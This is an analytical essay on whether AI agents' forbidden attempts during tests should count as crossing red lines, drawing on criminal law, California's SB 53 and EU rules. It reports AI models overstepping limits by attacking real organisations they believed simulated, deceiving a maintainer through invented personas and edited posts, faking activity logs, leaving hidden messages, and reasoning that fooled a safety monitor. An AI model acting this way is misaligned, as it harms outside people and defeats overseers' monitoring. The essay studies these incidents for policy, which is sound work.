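Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but wrongly thought it had permission to be there. Questioned during replays, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission. Most often it guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, but when asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had none. Stronger evidence that the company was real did not change its conduct. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from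 69% to 23%, and most of those involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero.

### A test with the internet switched on

On 4 August UK AISI disclosed a separate incident. According to its *Incident Report*, it had run a security exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Nobody had told them they were offline. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

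In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, and when somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The test may have encouraged the agents, because AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone and a mistake in some prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to succeed legitimately.

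AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which Mythos 5 thought it likely that GitHub, which hosts the project, was "genuinely real". Mythos 5 still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. An agent that believes the site is real but the people on it are invented sees no real victim, just as if it believed everything was fake.

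Like Claude, an OpenAI model has mistaken a real system for a simulated one. OpenAI (2026) reported on the same day that the model had attacked a real website in another of Irregular's tests, where the fictional target's name matched a real domain.

AISI returned to the question in October with *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the main incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. Agents on long tasks work from a written summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 edits, it still carried out the attack in every replay. When the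 summary included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for doubt. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion would presumably have produced some errors in the other direction. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is finishing the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

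Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, reporting that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives results from Anthropic's replays. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when an explicit warning about harm to real people was added beforehand. Once the attack was under way, it stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic attributes this to "momentum", in which the model becomes convinced by its own progress notes that it has already settled on an acceptable course.

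Newer models misbehave less often in simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real, because the newer Claude models suspect far more often that their conduct is being tested. They recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says its targets are fake, since Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person.

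All these accounts come from the organisations that built or ran the tests. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, is to review both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and staff. AISI said in October that it was sharing its transcripts too. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that a first scan of METR's own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

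### Honest mistakes and careless ones

A mistake of fact excuses a person if it means he lacked the state of mind the offence requires. A man who takes a stranger's umbrella, sure that it is his own, is not a thief. The English cases discuss the opposite mistake, in which a man takes his own umbrella meaning to steal it. Under section 2.04(1) of the Model Penal Code, an honest mistake is a defence to an offence that requires purpose or knowledge, however foolish the mistake was. If recklessness is enough, a person who knew there was a serious risk that he was wrong may still be guilty. If negligence is enough, so may a person who should have known of that risk.

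Section 2.02 defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person should be aware of the risk but is not.

Suppose an employer tells three workers to burn the contents of a shed and assures them it is all scrap, but some of the boxes belong to a neighbour. Each worker makes an honest and reasonable mistake by lighting a fire, then finds the neighbour's name on a box. The first assumes the neighbour must have agreed and keeps burning the boxes. The second decides the employer wrote the name there to make the scrap look convincing and also keeps burning them, while the third puts the fire out.

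The workers behave much like Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model. The employer's assurance excuses all three workers until they see the name. After that, the first two rely on their own guesses, which they could have checked by asking. The employer is also at fault for not looking in the shed, and Anthropic accepts that checking the machines' internet connections before the tests could have prevented the incidents.

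The agents in AISI's test had no assurance that they were offline, so if Mythos 5 believed the people were invented, that belief was its own inference from the start. That makes its mistake harder to excuse than those in July.

### An agent that is 90% sure

Suppose the payroll agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the server is a dummy. It enters the server to get a figure for its expense report, and the server turns out to hold the salaries of 400 real people. Because its only aim was to get the figure and it thought the salaries were unlikely to be real, it did not attempt to expose them. Whether it was reckless depends on the 10% chance it gave to the server being real.

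The agent was conscious of the risk, because it had estimated it at 10%. The Code sets no percentage for a substantial risk, and the stakes matter as well as the odds. Nobody would think that a 90% chance of an empty chamber justified pointing a revolver at someone and pulling the trigger. Exposing 400 salaries is much less serious than a death, but it is still a serious harm to risk for an expense report. The same 10% would hardly matter if the agent were only opening a public web page.

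The risk also has to be unjustifiable, and here the agent's position is weak. A surgeon may take a greater risk than 10% to save a life, but the payroll agent could have reported that the figure was missing, asked whether the server was live, or looked for itself. Suppose there is a sign that appears on 95% of real servers and 5% of dummies. By the ordinary rule for updating a probability, an agent that starts at 10% and sees the sign should conclude:

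chance that the server is real = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

If the sign is missing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. By looking once, the agent would therefore learn either that the server was probably real or that the danger was slight. An agent that doesn't look takes a risk it could have mostly removed.

An agent in a security exercise might reasonably start out much more than 90% sure that its target is simulated, since nearly all such exercises are and its developer has said that this one is. But even if it began with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the target was real, four independent signs of the same strength should raise that to about 93%. Mythos 5 came across signs that its target was real throughout a run of almost 1,900 actions. Not all of them were independent, but together they should have greatly raised its estimate that the target was real.

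When Anthropic's researchers interrupted replays to ask Mythos 5 about the risk, it sometimes gave answers much like the 90% agent's. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The researchers pointed out that it had said it would not take the step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most, though it had learned nothing new about the target. In the replays where it first admitted some chance of harm, it retreated to certainty 56% of the time when asked this question, and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%. These answers show how the model handles doubt when somebody raises it, but they do not prove that it had a figure in mind during the original run.

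### Doubts that the agent argues away

Under the Code, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. This rule does not cover the 90% agent, which saw only a 10% chance that the server was real. Opus 4.7 comes much closer to knowledge, because it usually said that the company was real.

American courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Mythos 5 does not clearly meet either condition. It usually said that its surroundings were simulated, and although it never tested this systematically, failing to test a belief is not the same as deliberately avoiding the truth. Anthropic calls the model's assessment biased and negligent. The research model was further from wilful blindness,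 because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before it reached the wrong answer.

This has the uncomfortable result that an agent that admits a 10% risk and goes ahead is reckless, while one that argues itself out of the same doubt is at most negligent, because it is no longer aware of the risk. One answer is to consider what the agent recognised earlier. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers to inserted questions. By the time it published the software, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. Someone who begins something dangerous knowing the risk has a poor excuse if they later persuade themselves that it is safe. But most of what Mythos 5 did at the earlier point was preparation, which it could still have abandoned.

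The law on drunkenness suggests another answer. Under section 2.08 of the Code, a court disregards a person's failure to notice a risk if he made himself drunk and would have noticed it sober. The fresh copies that judged the evidence piece by piece are a fair equivalent of the sober person, and they recognised most of it as real. But the comparison fails on fault, because the Code blames the drinker for getting drunk, and a model does not choose the training that biases its reasoning. The argument therefore supports restricting such a model more than blaming it.

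Biased reasoning also makes misconduct harder to detect. Anthropic used an AI monitor, built to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, to review the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor had access to the model's written reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify them as having no real stakes. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### When the supposed facts would also be misconduct

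A mistake is a weaker excuse if the person would have been doing wrong even if his belief had been true. Under section 2.04(2) of the Code, a person cannot use mistake as a defence if he would have been guilty of another offence had the situation been as he supposed. However, the court grades his crime as the offence he thought he was committing. A burglar who breaks into a house he believes is a shop is still guilty of burglary, but the court grades his crime as if the building had been a shop.

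The payroll agent disobeys whether or not the server is real, so mistaking a live server for a dummy does not excuse the disobedience. The mistake does mean that the agent is responsible only for breaking an instruction, not for exposing people's pay.

The July incidents are different. Anthropic had told its models to break in and had set no limits on where they could look, so if everything had been simulated, as the models supposed, attacking what they found would have been roughly what they were asked to do. Their excuse depends entirely on whether they really believed this. AISI's agents had less of an excuse because, according to OpenAI, their prompt identified the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. Even if the maintainer had been an invented character, Mythos 5 would have gone beyond the networks it had permission to attack. The breach is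 less clear than the payroll agent's, however, because nobody had told AISI's agents how they could use the internet.

Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. A clear boundary also makes it matter less whether the agent thinks a system is real, because the boundary applies either way. But an instruction may become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful step, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

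## What laws and developers' policies say about misconduct in tests

Several governments now require or encourage AI developers to report serious incidents, so a developer that catches an agent misbehaving in a test has to know whether the rules cover that misbehavior. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first such law in the United States. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

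SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or their alteration or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

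The deception clause also requires that the deception take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and that it demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

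Three of the four kinds require actual harm, so an impossible attempt cannot qualify under them. The fourth, the deception clause, could cover a failed attempt, because it appears to apply to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques "to subvert" its monitoring even if the monitoring detects the deception. Similarly, the old offence in *R v Goodchild* was complete once the defendant had given the substance with the forbidden intent.

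### How amendments narrowed the definition

*SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, contains an earlier version of the definition, with wording that was broader in most respects.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Any unauthorized access, alteration or removal | Only if death or bodily injury results |
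| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deceiving the developer | Any deception that subverts controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage |

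According to the committee's September analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Lowering the casualty threshold, however, broadened the bill. The July version already had the exclusion for tests, but the late amendments added the condition about catastrophic risk, which may exclude more conduct than the test exclusion does.

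The removal of property damage from the definition also matters for AI agents. Under the July wording, a break-in that damaged another company's property might have counted as a loss of control. Under the enacted wording, it counts only if somebody is hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections have their own definition, which FindLaw reproduces. It still covers property damage from unauthorized access to model weights, but not from loss of control, and it has the same exclusion for tests.

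### What "designed to elicit" covers

"This behavior" refers to the conduct described just before it, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Read literally, the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit that deception. It would not apply if a model unexpectedly falsified its developer's monitoring records during a test of hacking skill, because that test is designed to elicit hacking. The Legislature could have exempted everything that happens in a test by ending the exclusion at the word "evaluation".

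The obvious purpose of the exclusion is to spare developers from reporting deception that they set out to provoke. This purpose does not extend to deception that surprised them, which weighs against a broader reading. A developer could still argue that a test designed to provoke any kind of misconduct is also designed to elicit deception, since an agent that breaks a rule will often try to hide it. The phrase "outside of the context" also suggests something looser than "during".

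Suppose the payroll agent enters the dummy server and then alters the log that its developer uses to monitor it. The testers designed the test to elicit the entry but not the tampering, so the exclusion, read literally, does not cover the tampering. If they had left the log editable to see whether the agent would change it, the exclusion would apply. The agent's conduct and beliefs could be the same in both cases.

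Unlike the facts-as-believed test, SB 53's exclusion depends on what the testers intended, not on what the agent believed. An agent that believes it is really deceiving its developer causes no incident under the law if it is in a test of its honesty. An agent that falsifies its log during a hacking test may cause one, even if it suspects that the scenario is fake.

Many tests have more than one purpose, and the statute has no rule for them. Testers might build a coding exercise to measure skill and add a monitor that they hope the agent will try to fool. It would be sensible to ask whether they deliberately created the opportunity for the deception that occurred. A developer that recorded each test's purpose in advance could answer this easily, but one that decided afterwards would be tempted to claim it had been looking for any embarrassing result it found.

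Even when the exclusion does not apply, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets no baseline for the increase and does not specify how strong the evidence must be. An agent that hides a breach in an expenses task has shown that it will mislead its developer, but this is weak evidence of a risk of 50 deaths. The same deception by a model that can break into well-protected systems on its own would be much stronger evidence, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists evading control as one of the routes to catastrophe. Whether a deception is reportable may therefore depend largely on the model's abilities.

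### Three cases

The test exclusion is only one reason Anthropic's blackmail scenario is not a critical safety incident. The threat was also not deceptive, and it targeted an invented manager rather than the developer. If a model had lied to avoid its monitors as well, a developer could still invoke the exclusion by arguing that the researchers designed the scenario to elicit such conduct.

The committee nevertheless used the blackmail result to explain why the bill was needed. In its September analysis, it called the case "even more troubling" than earlier examples of models evading oversight, and argued that such behaviour raises substantial concerns even though it occurred in research settings. Lawmakers therefore treated misconduct in a simulation as a reason to legislate, but not as an event that must be reported.

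Test results can still reach the state by other routes. When a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. A blackmail test could appear in either kind of summary, but the developer decides how much detail to include.

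The hacking test with an unrequested attack is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident. The Institute for Law & AI notes that humans do not seem to have expressly instructed the agents to do this. The breach therefore resembles the unsupervised cyberattack in the definition of catastrophic risk, but it caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

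That leaves the deception clause. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That claim seems too broad. By KQED's account, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It designed the test to elicit attacks on the assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI.

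The agents may have deceived OpenAI in the required way. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a deceptive technique, and if OpenAI relied on the log to monitor the agents, faking it subverted that monitoring. The strongest reason for not reporting it would then be that it did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. That is at least debatable, because hundreds of agents had attacked another company.

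At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. In the remarks that Mission Local quotes, he does not rely on the test exclusion. METR published its findings about the agents' conduct later that month. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

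If the attack had been simulated, as in UK AISI's test of Astra, the case for reporting would be even weaker. The clause covers deception "against the frontier developer", but Astra deceived fictional software developers. Even a lie to AISI's staff might not count, because AISI is an outside tester. This is a gap, because outside testers are well placed to notice deception, and a model that deceives them may later deceive its developer.

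The exclusion for evaluations does not apply to ordinary work, but an incident there must still meet the other conditions to count. When Astra used a secret credential to read messages without asking, it exceeded its authority, but it would have met the deception clause only if it had also misled OpenAI to get around the company's controls. An agent that deceives a customer's staff is deceiving its user, not its developer. The user and the developer are likely to be the same only when the developer's own employees use the agent.

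OpenAI's replay of 54,218 past tasks from its employees falls between a test and ordinary work. OpenAI ran it as an evaluation to find misconduct, and an AI model simulated the results of every action. But the replay reproduced ordinary requests without adding pressure or bait, so there is a good argument that the exclusion for elicited deception does not cover deception found this way.

### Other governments' rules

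New York and Illinois copied most of California's definition. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that New York's RAISE Act has the same deception clause, with the same exclusion and risk condition, so the three cases should have the same outcome there. The governor signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

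Section 5 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the definition, in the version that lawmakers sent forward before the governor signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final law closely follows California's definitions. Section 15 of the earlier version shortens the deadline to 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer would have to decide quickly whether a test was designed to elicit the behavior observed in it.

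Illinois also adds a check on the developer's judgement by requiring independent safety audits, and it is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under section 10 of the earlier version, auditors examine each year from 2028 whether a large developer has followed its own published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. An auditor with access to unredacted documents could notice if a company had classed every awkward finding as behaviour it meant to elicit.

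The European Union's rule is simpler because it is based mainly on harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and helps developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its Commitment 9, companies that sign it report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. A report must include the harm caused and the people affected, among other things (Future of Life Institute, 2025). ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, gives the example of a model that has caused, or is reasonably suspected of having caused, serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

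Commitment 9 needs no exclusion for tests, because a test with no real victims cannot cause the harm that triggers a report. An agent that breaks into a dummy payroll server has not caused a serious incident, even if it believed the server was real. But an agent that leaves a test and seriously harms a real company may well have caused one, and the fact that it was being evaluated does not exempt the developer from reporting it. The European rule is stricter here than California's, which does not cover most property damage.

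Like California, the EU takes account of simulated misconduct outside incident reports. ALLAI notes that developers who sign the European Commission's code must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. The code treats a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, as a possible source of risk, and lets companies use propensities to define levels of risk. A finding that an agent tries to enter forbidden servers could therefore affect whether the developer considers the model safe to release, even though the finding would never appear in an incident report.

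OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the requirement would cover an attack on a real company that the sandbox happened to block. It would probably not cover an attack on a dummy server, because nothing the agent does there could expose a third party's information. A monitoring requirement also would not by itself oblige developers to report such conduct.

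*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and the state can hardly correct a misreading of the exclusion if it never learns of the case.

### What developers' own frameworks require

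SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also cover the risk of a model evading oversight when the company uses it internally, but it need not commit the company to a fixed response to any specific conduct. Developers' frameworks mostly take the same approach, setting thresholds for capabilities but no fixed responses to conduct.

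OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to having a behavioral trigger. If a High or Critical model shows both the ability and the propensity to undermine the company's safeguards, OpenAI must defend those safeguards again. Evidence from a simulated test could trigger that review, because such tests are the main way a developer would learn of the propensity before release. OpenAI would then have a harder case to make, but the finding would not cause an automatic halt. OpenAI is writing a new version of the framework, which may differ.

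Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, is also organised around dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". One group covers models that could understand their own situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. These levels are the most relevant to a deceptive agent, but they measure whether a model could do these things, not whether it has tried.

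Evidence from a simulation can be enough to show that an agent has reached an ability threshold, and the agent's beliefs hardly matter. An agent that secretly disables a realistic monitor in a test has shown that it can do so, whether it believed the situation was real or a game. Developers can therefore use simulated misconduct under their present frameworks without settling whether it was an attempt, but only as evidence of ability.

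According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Developers have paused work after agents misbehaved, but they decided case by case.

A company could bind itself more firmly without new legislation by writing into its framework that it will suspend an agent after a forbidden attempt in a realistic test. SB 53 would then require it to comply, and the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to the committee's September analysis. The company could later remove the rule, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

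### How public red-line proposals word their prohibitions

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI. The five red lines proposed in their statement cover self-replication and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception, but do not mention attempts or tests.

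Most of the lines prohibit an ability. Under them, for example, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. An agent shows the forbidden ability if it succeeds in copying itself in a sealed test, even if the testers told it to try, but not if it fails. These lines therefore don't distinguish obedient agents from disobedient ones.

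The line on power seeking is different because it prohibits taking actions to increase the system's power unduly. If "to" describes the action's purpose, an agent that tries to seize extra computing resources crosses the line even if it fails, and perhaps even if the resources were fake. If "to" describes the action's effect, a failed attempt does not count. The statement's wording allows both readings, and a drafter who wanted to include impossible attempts would have to say so.

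The deception line applies most directly to tests. It would forbid a system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how able or likely it is to cross the other lines. This could cover a model that behaves well only because it recognises its tests. A single lie that the testers catch would not be enough, because the system must be able to mislead people consistently.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched by scientists, former politicians and others during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. It leaves the wording to them. It cites deceptive and harmful behaviour that advanced AI systems have already exhibited as one reason for urgency. Its organisers' examples mostly prohibit particular uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons,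 or the development of systems with particular abilities, such as replicating themselves without authorization. None of the examples mentions attempts, so governments would have to decide whether an agent that tries and fails has crossed a line.

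## Should an attempt in a simulation cross a red line?

The argument that an agent crosses a red line by trying something forbidden in a test, where nothing was real, has three premises:

1. A red line exists to prevent a kind of conduct, not to blame anyone for it.
2. An agent that attempts the conduct, believing the setting is real, shows the same disposition as one that succeeds.
3. The attempt was harmless because of the test, not because of the agent.

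If these are true, a developer should respond to the attempt as it would to a success. The developer would learn little more about the agent by waiting for a real breach, and the delay would harm the people whose pay records leaked.

Halting a deployment limits what an agent can do next rather than punishing it for what it has done, so the harm it has already caused matters less than it would in assigning blame. People blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, but a traffic officer wants to stop both from driving.

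The argument depends mostly on the premise about disposition. A deceived agent behaves the same whichever server the testers give it, but this shows only that it tends to enter a server in circumstances that look like these. The attempt does not show how often such circumstances arise in ordinary work.

The premise about the test is true if the agent's method would have opened the live server, and false if the agent lacked the skill to get into any server. The premise may also claim more than the test shows. If an agent enters, sees a column of salaries and leaves without copying any, it has shown that it will break into a server, but not that it will leak what it finds.

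### "It was only a test"

Developers can reply that the attempt was only part of a test. If the agent believed the server was real, this is the same argument that the House of Lords accepted in *Anderton v Ryan* and rejected a year later. The court disregarded Mrs Ryan's belief that her video recorder was stolen, and so treated her as having made an ordinary purchase. Developers who make this reply likewise disregard the agent's belief that the salaries were real, and so treat it as a program reading names that the testers made up.

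Lord Bridge abandoned the argument because every failed attempt looks innocent if we set aside what the person believed. The developer's version has the same fault. Suppose the server had been live and the agent had tried a password that expired the day before. Few developers would ignore that run, even though, if we set aside the agent's belief, it only typed some useless characters into a box and nobody lost anything.

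A developer could answer that an expired password might have worked on another day, whereas the dummy server never held real salaries. This is a better argument, and objectivists would recognise it as one about danger. But it concerns the danger of what the agent has already done, and the red line is meant to prevent the next attempt, when the server may be real.

The parallel with the law is weaker if "it was only a test" means that the agent knew it was in a test. Lord Bridge thought that a man who knows he is stabbing a bolster does nothing wrong, so his reasoning does not answer that claim. Shivpuri made a similar claim about his powder, and the jury did not believe him. But models under test often suspect a simulation, and some write this down before they act, so a developer's claim that the model knew is more plausible than Shivpuri's was.

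In other ways the case for counting attempts is stronger for AI agents than for people. Yeager writes that "blame has no place when the prohibited harm never had a chance to occur". He may be right about blame, but a developer could agree and still keep the payroll agent away from live servers. He adds that people whose attempts are hopelessly unrealistic may need "some sort of reprogramming". That is a figure of speech when applied to people, but developers routinely retrain models to correct their behaviour.

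### Proving what the agent believed

The argument covers only agents that believed the setting was real, and nobody can yet read a model's beliefs reliably. A developer could dispute every finding by claiming that the model knew it was in a simulation, and a regulator might never be able to settle the dispute.

Courts have the same difficulty with people and often resolve it without a confession. Yeager describes a Missouri case of 1902 in which Newton Mitchell fired through a window at the bed where he expected John Warren to be asleep, but Warren had seen him prowling outside and gone upstairs for the night. Mitchell knew the house's layout because he had once lodged there, and he was open about wanting Warren's wife. From these facts, it was reasonable to conclude that he thought he was shooting at Warren.

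The quality of the decoy is also evidence. The dummy deer in the Missouri hunting case was a real hide that a taxidermist had stuffed, with reflective tape for eyes. Yeager thinks that shooting at it in the woods was an attempt to take protected wildlife, but that it would be absurd to convict someone for shooting at it in a grocery aisle.

Testers know what the agent had read about the server before it went in, and they can ask outsiders whether the dummy would fool a careful person. They can also vary the cues and run the agent again. This will not produce certainty, but holding back a model requires less proof than sending someone to prison.

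A drafter could also give less weight to what the model believes. In its July account of its models' break-ins, Anthropic wrote that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on the model's understanding of its situation. Yet it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour by going as far as it did, "regardless of what it believed about its environment". Both statements can be true if a model should be careful even when it thinks nothing is real, because it may be wrong.

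A red line could reflect this by excusing an agent only if somebody with authority had told it that the target was fake, not if it had concluded this by itself. The log would usually show whether the agent had been told. The excuse would need a limit, though, because Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its setting was a simulation when it was not. The rule would also deny the excuse to agents that had correctly worked out that a target was fake. That seems acceptable for the payroll agent, since it had been told to stay off the server whatever was on it.

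### When the scenario pushes the agent

Testers write the scenario, and a determined tester may be able to push almost any agent into misconduct. In the blackmail study, the researchers kept adding details until blackmail looked like the only way out. Criminal lawyers call the equivalent complaint about the police "entrapment."

Entrapment is a complete defence in American federal law. According to *Entrapment*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the defence requires that the government induced the crime and that the defendant was not predisposed to commit it.

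The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) is a leading case on predisposition. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought two magazines with photographs of nude boys, which was legal at the time. Congress then outlawed receiving sexually explicit pictures of minors by post, and postal inspectors found his name on the bookshop's mailing list. Over 26 months, two government agencies wrote to him as five invented organisations and a pen pal. In several letters, they criticised censorship or defended sexual freedom. When the agencies finally offered him illegal material, he ordered it, and they arrested him. They found nothing else in his house to suggest that he collected such material.

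The court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The majority held that prosecutors had to prove he was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him. By the time he placed the order, the government might have created that disposition itself. The majority thought that if agents had simply offered him the material and he had promptly bought it, he probably could not have put an entrapment defence to the jury.

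Justice O'Connor dissented, pointing out that Jacobson had accepted both offers he received. She thought the question was whether he was disposed to commit the crime when agents first suggested it, not when they first wrote to him. She feared that every bribe-taker would now claim that the description of the money had made him want to take it.

English law does not recognise entrapment as a defence. In an earlier case, Lord Fraser remarked that Eve's excuse that the serpent had beguiled her was at most a plea in mitigation. But judges can stop a prosecution that abuses the court's process, and in *R v Looseley* (2001) the House of Lords explained when a police trap makes a prosecution abusive. Lord Nicholls accepted ordinary test purchases, such as plain-clothes officers buying single cans of lager from a shopkeeper whose licence did not allow him to sell them. He objected to an undercover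 officer badgering a vulnerable addict for drugs and offering more and more money until the addict gives in. He thought the addict's crime could readily be called "state-created crime".

As a guide, he asked whether the police had done no more than present an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit the crime, behaving as other people might have. The Court of Appeal applied this guide in *Moore & Anor, R. v* (2013). Undercover officers had sold Mia Moore cheap goods, and one of them then asked whether anybody in the area had cocaine. She immediately offered to get it by the ounce and named a price. The court said she needed no persuasion. In a case the House of Lords decided together with *Looseley*, officers had offered a man a profitable trade in cheap cigarettes, and he got them heroin in return. Most of the judges thought the trial judge had been entitled to stop that prosecution.

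Lord Hoffmann even said that a defendant's predisposition was irrelevant, because judges stop entrapment cases to restrain the state, not to help a defendant who is assumed to be guilty. The need to restrain the state hardly applies to AI testing. He also objected to police tempting people in order to expose their bad character and punish them, but a good test is meant to expose an agent's bad tendencies.

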